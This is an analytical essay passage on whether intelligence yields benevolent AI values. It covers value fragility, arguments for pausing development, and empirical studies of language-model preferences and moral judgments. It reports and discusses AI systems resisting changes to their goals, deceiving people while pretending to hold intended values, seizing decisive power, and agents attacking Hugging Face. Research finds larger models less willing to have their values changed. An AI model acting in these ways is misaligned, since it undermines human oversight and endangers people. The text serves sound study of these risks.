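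Neither Pinker's view nor Alexander's lends much support to convergent benevolence. If Pinker is right, a system could be superb at engineering and poor at ethics. If Alexander is right, moral reasoning should improve along with other abilities, which would make an AI more likely to discover moral truths but not more likely to act on them. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander himself has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

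Pinker's optimism does not depend on intelligence bringing good values either. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being smart is different from wanting something, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He concluded that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. Bostrom draws a more worrying conclusion from much the same premise, because staying in existence and keeping its goals intact would help an AI achieve almost anything it wanted. The dispute between Pinker and Alexander has less bearing on speed than its tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants it banned.

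### Whether power selects for benevolence

The argument from cooperation does not depend on the existence of moral truths. Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher in artificial general intelligence, uses a version of it while attacking Amodei's proposal to slow AI down in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He follows the biologist E. O. Wilson in distinguishing two kinds of natural selection. Competition between individuals favours looking after oneself, while competition between groups favours members who make sacrifices for the group. Goertzel thinks that individual competition produced many of the traits people call evil, that group competition produced many of those they call good, and that "the good guys usually win".

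A standard model from game theory shows when good behaviour is in an agent's interest. Two agents deal with each other repeatedly, and each gets 3 in every round in which both cooperate. An agent that cheats gets 5 in that round, but its partner then stops cooperating, so the cheat gets 1 in every later round. If an agent values the next round at δ times the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so a patient agent will behave well whatever its values are.

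If one agent becomes so powerful that its partner can no longer punish it, it still receives 3 in every round after it cheats. Cheating is then worth 5 + 3δ/(1 − δ), which is 2 more than cooperating, however patient the agent is. An AI that behaved well because it needed people would lose that reason once it could manage without them.

A group of AI systems might keep needing one another, but that would give them no reason to be kind to humans. Goertzel himself writes that "pure group selection gives you ants", and ants cooperate closely within a colony while fighting other colonies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were, by Amodei's account, willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

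Bostrom describes how cooperation could become more lasting. An agent might miss out on good deals because others do not trust it to keep its promises. It could solve this by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting others check that it had done so. It would then keep its promises even after it became powerful enough to break them. But humans would have to make the deal while they still had something to offer, and they would need a reliable way to inspect the AI's goals. Keeping promises is also only a small part of being good, since an agent can keep a promise to help with something terrible.

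Pressure from other agents can change an AI's goals more completely. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger AI devoted to preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal. Since accepting leads to more paperclips, the maximiser agrees. Its new goal happens to be attractive, but a captor with a monstrous goal could have used the same method.

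The cooperation argument therefore works best when power stays widely spread and AI systems continue to need people. A sudden leap by one system would end both conditions. A race adds another danger under Goertzel's own theory, because he thinks struggle over limited resources is what usually pushes people, companies and nations into grandiosity and evil. This is some reason to want less intense competition, even if he is right that Amodei's plan mixes sincere worry, self-interest and elitism.

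### Morality learned from human text

Bostrom thought that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Language models instead begin by learning to predict human writing, and to do that well they have to capture a great deal about what people admire, resent and forgive. The essay on orthogonality mentions that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 could discuss morality as coherently as other subjects.

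This argument is more down-to-earth than the one from rational insight. It does not require moral realism, and it can hold even if some possible minds would never respond to moral reasons, because developers are not choosing minds at random. But it gives reason to expect only the morality found in human writing, which includes plenty of cruelty and centuries of arguments for slavery.

A system can also represent human values accurately without sharing them, as a novelist may understand a murderer well enough to write a convincing one. Aaronson points out that the paperclip maximiser in the standard story would have mastered human moral philosophy in order to deceive people. He finds it hard to believe that it would never use this knowledge to question its own goal, though he accepts that this is possible. Companies also train their models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, which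 may change the behaviour the models learned by imitation. Researchers can test existing models to see how much of that behaviour survives.

In the simple model, good values that a system learns from people raise s, the chance that alignment succeeds, but leave c, the credence in convergence, unchanged. Unlike values reached through rational insight, they do not come "whatever developers do", because developers choose what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward. Someone impressed by how decently today's models behave could therefore still support a delay, if another year would let developers learn how to keep more capable models equally decent.

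### From good values to speed

Suppose that someone finds rational insight plausible. To conclude that developers should hurry because AI will become good by itself, that person also has to think that the goodness will arrive in time and that people will like the result. The full argument needs five claims:

1. There are moral truths.
2. AI systems will discover them.
3. The discovery will move those systems to act, strongly enough to override their other goals.
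4. All this will happen before the systems have enough power to do lasting harm.
5. The true morality is kind to people who are alive now.

Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, far below the 0.95 at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before, in which a year's delay loses 0.1.

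| Probability of each claim | Probability of all five | Value of one more year of alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A person who is 80% sure of each of the five claims should think that an extra year of waiting gains more than thirteen times what it loses. Launching at once becomes the better choice only at about 99% for each claim. Few philosophers would be that sure that moral truths exist, let alone that the other four claims are true. The essay on orthogonality puts the probability of moral realism at 85%.

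Multiplying probabilities in this way can make almost any conclusion look unlikely, because it leaves out other ways the conclusion could be true. Suppose that where rational insight fails, cooperation has a 30% chance of making AI systems good. The credence in convergence then rises from 0.33 to 0.53. Even then, an extra year is worth about nine times what it loses.

The claim about timing has received less attention than the first three, and it may be the weakest. The essay's author assumes that a dangerous AI would quickly become very intelligent in all respects and would come to see what is worth pursuing along the way. But a system might need only exceptional skill in hacking or biology to do lasting harm, just as humans were able to build nuclear weapons without first agreeing about ethics.

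Someone who expects wisdom to come later than power might want to rush through the dangerous period in between. Hurrying helps only if the danger builds up over time, but much of it may come from creating a powerful, unwise system at all. One reason, from Bostrom, is that an agent can usually achieve more of its present goals by preventing anyone from changing them. The first powerful system might therefore use its head start to stop a wiser one from replacing it.

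The last claim, that true morality is kind to existing people, may also be false. Häggström discusses a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what might follow if morality required only maximising pleasure. An AI that acted on this would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would leave the Milky Way to humans and their descendants and convert the other hundred billion galaxies.

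Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it. The essay's author is willing to accept this, writing that "if it's objectively good to kill us, then we should be killed". Anyone who agrees can drop the fifth claim, raising the total probability from 0.33 to 0.41. But that person has moved from convergent benevolence to successionism, and is no longer offering the public an AI that will be good to them.

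Even certainty about all five claims would give only a modest reason to hurry. If intelligence reliably brings good values, it will still do so in ten years, and by waiting people would lose only the benefits that AI could have brought in the meantime. People who are less certain could test their belief with pilots. If good values come from rational insight, AI values should improve as systems become more intelligent, without extra effort from developers.

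The best-developed version of this argument comes from a writer who doesn't call for faster AI development. He puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50% and the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%. He concludes that people who expect almost certain doom should be more hopeful, and that "people should do way more research".

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once believed that greater intelligence brings good values, a view he now opposes, and he concluded that AI should be developed quickly. In 1996, aged seventeen, he published *Staring into the Singularity*, an online essay urging humanity to create superintelligence as soon as possible. He was appalled that 150,000 people were dying every day. In 2000 he founded his institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI.

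He looked back on this period in a series of essays in 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than humans could. To people who doubted that anything was right, he answered that if life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so one can ignore that possibility and plan as though life has meaning.

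*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes a similar move, which it calls the realist's wager. It gives a probability of about 50% that, if realism is false, nothing matters and human extinction would not be bad. It therefore sets aside half of the 15% probability it gives to antirealism, and treats realism as if it were 92.5% likely. A commenter objects that someone can deny that morality is independent of human minds and still, as a human being, not want humanity to die out. Yudkowsky came to see his own mistake in much the same way. He had assumed that if anything was right, every mind would find it compelling. But a superintelligence might not care about anything humans care about, and its indifference would still matter a great deal to humans.

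Yudkowsky's hurry made sense given what he believed in 1996. About 150,000 people died each day, or a little under 1% of the world's population each year. If only people alive at the time count, and everyone who dies before superintelligence arrives loses an equal share of a good future, a year's delay loses about 0.94 percentage points in the simple model, instead of the earlier 0.1. If alignment work adds two percentage points a year to the chance of success, launching at once is the better choice for anyone more than about 53% sure of convergence, and he was much surer than that.

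His view changed gradually. Around 2000 he began to study how to build morality into an AI. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he says he at first treated this work as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to have no meaning, and so avoided admitting that his original theory was wrong. The work led him to think of AI systems as physical processes that would do whatever their design made them do. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising that he could have destroyed the world. He now thought that developers had to get an AI's goals right before they switched it on, even if that took much longer.

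Giving up his belief in convergence removed his reason to rush, but it did not immediately make him an advocate of stopping. For years he hoped that his institute would work out how to build a safe superintelligence. He concluded that nobody should build such systems only after he lost confidence that alignment research would succeed in time, and in 2023 he called for a worldwide shutdown in an article for *Time* magazine.

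## Value fragility and the case for a pause

By 2009, Yudkowsky no longer believed that intelligence brings good values with it. In his essay *Value is Fragile* that year, he argued instead that a good future can come only from human values, passed on almost intact. Unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morality in detail, he wrote, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". This claim supports a halt in AI development only when combined with several other premises.

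### Why one missing value might ruin the future

The argument starts from the complexity of value, the idea that what people care about does not reduce to one simple thing such as pleasure. Yudkowsky's description of a civilisation worth having includes conscious beings, enjoyable experiences, variety, contact with something beyond one's own feelings, learning, discovery and free choice. He thinks each of these short phrases stands for a great deal of detail.

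Next Yudkowsky imagines minds that share nearly all of these values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about what the feelings refer to, might spend eternity feeling that it had helped a friend or made an important discovery, without doing either. A system that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a system is possible. He thinks more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal by itself, but not that all of them would be.

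Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only to a mind that dislikes it, so a superintelligence would not necessarily avoid it. In his view, any intelligent agent has reason to try different options for a while, but most would then do best, by their own standards, to stick with the best one they had found. He regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution. This part of his argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, since a mind that could reason its way to the right values would come to value novelty even if its designers had left it out.

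Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could not understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone with the human taste for strangeness and variety works to bring it about.

A future that lacks just one important value could be worth nothing, depending on how values combine. Suppose ten values matter, and a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each. Its worth could be the product of the ten scores times 100, or their sum times 10. A future that scores 1 on nine values and 0 on the tenth is worth 0 if the scores are multiplied and 90 if they are added.

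| Scores on the ten values | Worth if the values multiply | Worth if the values add |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.9 | 90 | 99 |
| All at 0.9 | 35 | 90 |
| One at 1, nine at 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the simple model of delay, B is the worth of the alternative to a good future. If values multiply, B would be 0 for an AI that missed one value completely, and an extra year of alignment work would be worth 2. If values add, B would be 90 and the extra year would be worth only 0.2.

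Yudkowsky gives no formula, but his examples fit multiplication, because variety and discovery seem to be worth little if nobody is conscious. Other values seem more additive, since a future without music would be poorer, but few people would call it worthless. If an AI missed nearly everything, as in the last row, the choice between adding and multiplying would hardly matter.

An AI may produce something it does not care about. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. Similarly, if learning helped an AI reach its other goals, there would be plenty of learning in its future even if the AI did not value learning for its own sake.

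### Whether small errors would be fatal

Grace points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that leaving out a value entirely is an odd kind of small error. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person who lists human values from memory may forget boredom. But AI systems that learn faces from many examples almost never leave out the nose. Grace thinks that if AI systems learned her values equally well, they might act on those values better than she does.

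She adds that human values span a range. People would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, the future it would choose should be no worse, on average, than one that other people would choose. The important questions are then how close to human values an AI's values need to be, and whether training can get them that close. She allows for one serious exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values and whose real values could be almost anything.

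The comparison with faces may also fail for very powerful systems. A program that draws typical faces does not search every possible image for the one that best fits its idea of a face, but a superintelligence might search that way for the best possible future. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, connects this worry to a version of Goodhart's law, which holds roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Exam results, for instance, are a fair guide to which pupils understand a subject, but a search through every possible way of getting full marks would soon turn up stealing the answers. In the same way, an AI's standard and the human one might agree about ordinary choices but diverge at the extremes. If they diverged completely, the future that the AI ranked highest would be no better for humans than a random arrangement of matter.

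Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because someone would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Some errors are harmless however hard an AI optimises. Suppose its goal is U + W, where U is a complete and correct account of human values and W is an unrelated goal that can never contribute more than one unit. The AI will never give up more than one unit of U for W. If the best possible future scores 100 on U, the AI's future will score at least 99. *On the fragility of values* concludes from a case like this that values are fragile while people are trying to define them but fairly robust afterwards. This result depends on the limit on W. If W rose with every extra paperclip, the AI might sacrifice everything else to increase it.

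Grace also doubts that companies will want to build systems that maximise anything so relentlessly. An AI whose job was to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast as a good manager does, without inventing technology to manipulate people's brains. If relentless maximisers tend to cause disasters, their users have a reason to prefer less relentless systems.

Jenner (2022) replies that Grace's objections fail against a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk, and that current alignment techniques are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. That may be right, but the argument then depends less on the fragility of value and more on the unreliability of training.

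### How Yudkowsky and Soares reach a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put much of the weight there too. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die. They still hold that only a very narrow set of motives would keep an AI on the side of human flourishing in all circumstances. To this they add three claims:

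1. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals that its developers choose.
2. A superhuman AI would gain decisive power over humanity.
3. Developers would get no second try.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that developers grow an AI more than they engineer it. They begin with billions of random numbers, which an automated process repeatedly adjusts by small amounts until the system gives useful answers. This process selects for behaviour and shapes motives only indirectly. Evolution worked in a similar way. It favoured early humans who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness. Once their descendants had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise end up wanting something that merely accompanied approval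 during training. With more power, it might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something stranger that has nothing to do with people.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect such an AI to hate anyone. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, even though most people wish orangutans well. They also don't claim to know how an AI would win. Someone who plays chess against the program Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would win, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without rest.

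Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure of this kind to learn from it. Developers can test weaker systems first, and good results would be reassuring if a system's motives stayed the same as it became more powerful. The example of sucralose is meant to show why those motives might change. A taste for sweetness served people well while their choice of food was limited, but it now also draws them to sucralose, which has almost no nutritional value.

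Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third question bears on the claim that there is no second try, because if AI systems gained power gradually, developers might discover bad motives in systems they could still switch off.

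People's lives are at stake as well as the value of the distant future. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of AI that learns the way the human brain does, gives two separate reasons for opposing an AI that kills everyone: the long-run future would probably be bad, and people do not want AIs to murder them or their children. The second reason does not depend on the fragility of value, so it would justify a halt even if the AI went on to fill the galaxy with delightful beings.

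Whether value is fragile matters more if people survive an AI takeover. One commenter on Byrnes's post thinks an AI that took over would probably not kill everyone, because it might be slightly kind or might gain something by keeping people alive, but still sees a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. If humanity survived with a small share of the universe, someone who thinks value is fragile would still regard the rest as wasted.

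### Whether a halt would help

A halt might not make the right values more likely, even if a future with slightly wrong values would be worthless. Fragility raises the stakes of launching an AI, but that doesn't justify a delay that doesn't help. Fragility can also affect how much research achieves. Suppose alignment succeeds only if developers get each of ten values right. Today they have a 50% chance with each value, independently of the others, and each year of research adds two percentage points to each chance. If p is the chance of getting any one value right, the chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰. The last column below uses the simple model's original figures and assumes that convergence is certainly false.

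| Length of halt | Chance of getting each value right | Chance of getting all ten right | Expected value of launching afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 5 years | 60% | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 10 years | 70% | 2.8% | 1.8 |
| 20 years | 90% | 34.9% | 32.9 |
| 25 years | 100% | 100% | 97.5 |

Under these assumptions, a five-year pause achieves almost none of the benefit that a 25-year pause would. Improving one of the ten values does little good while the other nine are probably wrong, so most of the benefit comes at the end of the 25 years. Someone who sees little gain from a year or two of alignment research may therefore still have good reason to support a long pause.

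The same reasoning can support a permanent ban instead of a pause. If research stalled with the chance for each value at 70%, launching would never be worth more than about 3, while never building was worth 50 in the earlier example.

Real progress is unlikely to be so regular. One good method might get all ten values right at once, for instance by making an AI care about whatever people would want on reflection. The right length for a halt would then depend on when somebody found that method. A halt on building stronger systems might also slow the search, if Amodei is right that researchers can learn only a limited amount from weak ones.

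Yudkowsky and Soares can accept much of this. Their prediction applies to current techniques and understanding, so they leave open that a very different science of AI could make superintelligence safe. Their case for a halt also doesn't depend on research advancing quickly. If launching superintelligence today would almost certainly be fatal, a halt preserves what people already have, as long as the halt lasts and no other disaster intervenes. They cite the Cold War and the response to ozone depletion as evidence that countries can manage such restraint. The ozone case is only partly reassuring, because industry could find substitutes for the banned chemicals, and superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

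### Futures run by other people

A halt leaves humans in charge, which helps only if humans would do better than the AI. Carlsmith argues that the usual case for value fragility also counts against other humans. Yudkowsky thinks a future of endless repetition, or of pleasant illusions, would be worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends hold moral views on which such futures would be fine. If they still held those views after reflection, giving them control of the universe would be about as bad, by Yudkowsky's standards, as giving it to a paperclip maximiser.

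People who agree about ordinary choices can want opposite things in extreme cases, as Forethought also warns. In Carlsmith's example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, whereas negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They often agree about charity, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

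The usual explanation of why AI values would go wrong also applies to humans. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of conflicting impulses, whose final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that an agent's false beliefs get corrected when its predictions fail, but nothing in the world corrects its goals. Carlsmith observes that human minds are tangled too, and that nothing in the world corrects their goals either. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even their own later selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to anyone. He thinks that plenty of humans would create a far better future than an AI that fills the world with paperclips, and he wants to know which assumption keeps the reasoning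 from going that far.

The value of a pause depends on how good its supporters would find a future shaped by other people's values. Suppose Anna supports a pause, knowing that a successfully aligned AI will follow other people's values instead of hers. If she would rate that future at only 20 out of 100 and a misaligned AI's future at 0, an extra year of alignment work is worth 0.4 to her, compared with 2 if she rated the aligned future at 100. Launching at once is then better if her credence in convergence is above 0.75, rather than 0.95. If she would rate the aligned future at only 5, the extra year merely makes up for what the delay loses, even if she is certain that convergence is false. To support a pause on these grounds, she has to think that value is fragile enough that a misaligned AI's future would lack it, but not so fragile that a future shaped by other people's values would lack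 it too, which assumes a good deal of moral convergence among humans.

The online discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* offers reasons to assume moral convergence. Human brains are very similar, and people have come to agree on many moral questions. Those who still disagree can negotiate and trade. Selfish wishes mostly concern a person's own life, not the arrangement of distant galaxies, so the universe's vast resources could satisfy nearly all of them. Soares holds that it should not matter who builds the AI, because many starting points ought to lead to the same good result.

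Carlsmith calls strong convergence on reflection a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also asks why developers could not give AI systems wishes that are easy to satisfy, if human wishes are. Because human brains are similar, people are more likely to converge with each other than with an arbitrary AI, but nobody has shown that this similarity is enough to produce strong convergence. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* goes further and argues that people could miss most of what the future might offer even if they stayed in control.

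People who fear extinction have a simpler reply, that arguing over whose values should win makes no sense while everyone is about to die. Carlsmith agrees that people sometimes need to put their differences aside. But this reply is based on survival, so it supports a halt whether or not value is fragile.

He suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent with unlimited power. Humans have never shared one set of values. They live together partly because laws, rivals and divided government keep anyone from becoming a dictator, so they rarely find out what their neighbours would do with that much power. But he does not think a balance of power is enough. If several AIs divided the universe between staples and drawing pins, the result would be little better than a universe full of paperclips, and humans with nothing to offer would have no say in how it was divided.

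A reader of Carlsmith's essay questions whether powerful agents with different values are a threat in themselves. If they were, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer has different values and dilutes everyone else's power. Yet the reader doubts that life would be better with 800 million people than with 8 billion. The comparison works only if AI systems join society much as people do, and the reader accepts that things could go very badly if those systems were warlike or banded together against humans. Someone persuaded by this argument would want to prevent any system from gaining a decisive lead, which might require slower development but not necessarily a complete halt.

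### Whether an antirealist has grounds to prefer human values

Yudkowsky traces human values to accidents of evolution, which raises the question of why anyone should defend them against an AI's values. *What is human morals and metamorals?* discusses comments in which the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. One commenter replied that it had been lucky, but that any intelligent species would approve of whatever values it happened to evolve.

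The blogger nostalgebraist finds this position absurd, in a post that Byrnes quotes at length. He compares people who fear AI to a soldier who kills for his flag while admitting that he would wave a different one if he had been born in another country. The soldier cannot argue with his enemies, because by his own account nothing favours his side, and he can only say, "It is the most important thing, and there is no reason for it."

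Byrnes, a committed antirealist, accepts the comparison. If he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value pain and suffering. He wasn't, so he opposes them, and he sees no reason to want to give up the things he cares about most. He thinks nostalgebraist uses "good" to mean whatever would motivate every intelligent being on reflection, and that nothing is good in that sense. Byrnes uses the word for a cluster of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and an end to suffering.

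He seems right that an antirealist can have reasons for taking sides. Anna can return the wallet because she cares about its owner, without believing that every possible mind would do the same. But she cannot claim that a thief who feels no such concern has overlooked a fact. Her reasons will persuade only people who already share some of her concerns.

That limitation matters when acting on one person's values harms another. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that a theory of ethics has to justify putting people in jail, and that an appeal to one's own feelings is a poor justification. A worldwide halt would also harm people, such as patients who hope that AI will cure them. An antirealist who wants a halt has to find values that those people share. Survival is an easy one to find, but agreement about what should happen to distant galaxies would be much harder to reach.

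Realists also face a difficulty in arguing for a pause. If some values are correct regardless of what anyone thinks, human values might not be the correct ones, and an AI might come closer to the truth than people do. A realist who also accepts externalism can still support a pause, because an AI might know the moral truth and not act on it. Antirealism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for supporting a pause.

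Byrnes and nostalgebraist also disagree about what AI systems would be like. Nostalgebraist cannot imagine brilliant AIs, each with its own silly goal, never noticing how much they lose by ruthlessly undercutting one another. Byrnes answers that selfish agents can cooperate too, as companies do through contracts, audits and reputation. He adds that some very capable people feel no compassion, and says that one of the two sociopaths he has known well became head of research at a major university.

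Byrnes most wants to avoid a future in which no being values friendship, compassion or connection for its own sake. He offers this as a moral claim he cannot prove, though he expects his ancestors back to the Pleistocene would have agreed. His claim is far less demanding than Yudkowsky's claim that the future must inherit human morality in detail. Byrnes thinks such feelings are necessary but not sufficient for a good future, so many futures could meet his condition but not Yudkowsky's.

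Barnett takes a view much closer to nostalgebraist's in a forum post. He expects even unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts. He would be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values.

Neither nostalgebraist nor Byrnes treats an AI's values as a random draw from all possible values. Byrnes argues that if nothing in an AI's design or training gives it a tendency to be kind for its own sake, developers should not expect one to appear. He calls that condition "a very big 'if'", because something might well give it that tendency. Whether anything does depends on how the system learns, what data and tasks its developers train it on, and whether they can use tests to distinguish real kindness from a convincing imitation.

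## What values AI systems acquire in practice

Convergent benevolence and value fragility lead people to expect different things of current AI systems. If good values come with intelligence, more capable models should behave better than less capable ones even when nobody has trained them to. Models from different companies should also come to agree on moral questions, and thinking for longer should bring them closer together. People who think value is fragile usually expect training to produce values that look right in training but turn out wrong elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple case in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

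The optimistic prediction is hard to test because companies give every model a good deal of further training before they release it. Once a model has learned to predict human writing, they fine-tune it (train it on a smaller set of examples) and apply reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Some of this later training is for skills and some is for good conduct. A new model may behave better than an old one because it is more intelligent or because its makers worked harder on its conduct.

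### Preferences that become more consistent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything that deserves the name of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

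P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ² is the variance of that value when the model is asked repeatedly, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x has an average value of 2, y has an average value of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

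The scores fit the choices of larger models better than the choices of smaller ones. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of the sampled cases for the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they scored highest more than 60% of the time. Capable models also had more similar scores to one another than weaker models did.

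Models with more consistent preferences did not reliably have better values. Optimists would welcome the finding that larger models were, with some exceptions, more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal preservation.

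These were stated preferences about imagined outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that the models resist real attempts to change them. Other researchers have found much less consistency. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 five times each, with settings that allow little randomness. More than half the questions in one subjective task, choosing an emoji to go with a text, got inconsistent answers. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that models judged closely related cases inconsistently even when told to follow a single ethical theory.

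The two sets of findings are more compatible than they look. A model that chooses one option 84% of the time will give the same answer five times in a row only about 42% of the time, so it can look inconsistent on most such questions and still have a definite preference on average. But an agent that makes a decision once acts on a single answer, which may go against its usual preference.

### Whether models agree on moral questions

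*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models from American and Chinese companies on 100 moral scenarios. Each model answered once immediately and once after reasoning at length. Agreement among the models was 0.78 when they answered immediately, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reasoning made no statistically detectable difference to this score.

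Almost all the disagreement came from 21 scenarios on which the immediate answers agreed little more than chance would predict. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios before reasoning and 6.7 after it. This increase is weak evidence for optimism about moral convergence, because scenarios singled out for unusual disagreement will often show less of it on a second asking, whatever happens in between. The amount of reasoning also varied about eighty-fold, from an average of 33 tokens (pieces of words) per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Reasoning changed the ethical theory a model cited more often than it changed the model's verdict, so the theory may often have been a justification for a verdict the model would have given anyway.

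Longer reasoning can also make a model easier to mislead. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested prompts that invoke a moral authority to push a model towards a worse answer. GPT-4o gave in about 10% of the time at baseline, 32% when it reasoned for a sentence or two, and 56% with no limit on its reasoning. On factual questions, the nine models in the study gave in more readily to pressure towards the right answer than towards the wrong one, but on moral questions the direction made almost no difference. A system that could perceive moral truths ought to find good moral arguments more persuasive than bad ones.

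Models often agree with people too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), most models closely followed the majority verdict of human annotators, and the leading models agreed with one another even more than the annotators did. But the models and the annotators gave different kinds of moral reasons for the same verdicts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for the Moral Machine, a large study of whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. Larger models matched the human participants' overall preferences, but where people were divided, each model almost always gave the same answer.

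The evidence on whether models agree more as they become more capable is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that they do. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found lasting differences between companies' models in how much weight they give to moral concerns such as loyalty. It also found that more capable models from every major company differed more from a human baseline. One suggested explanation is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. The sample was small, but if the finding holds up, capable models may be moving away from human values even as they become more like one another.

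### Shared data and shared reasoning

Models may agree because they have all reasoned to the same truths, or because they learned from much the same texts and had similar fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains most of the similarity they found.

Agreement among AI models is evidence that all intelligent minds converge on one morality only if models would be less likely to agree without such convergence. Suppose that models would agree 95% of the time if reasoning led every mind to one morality, and would still agree 90% of the time if it did not, because they share training data. Someone who thought convergence was 50% likely should then raise that to only about 51% after learning that models agree.

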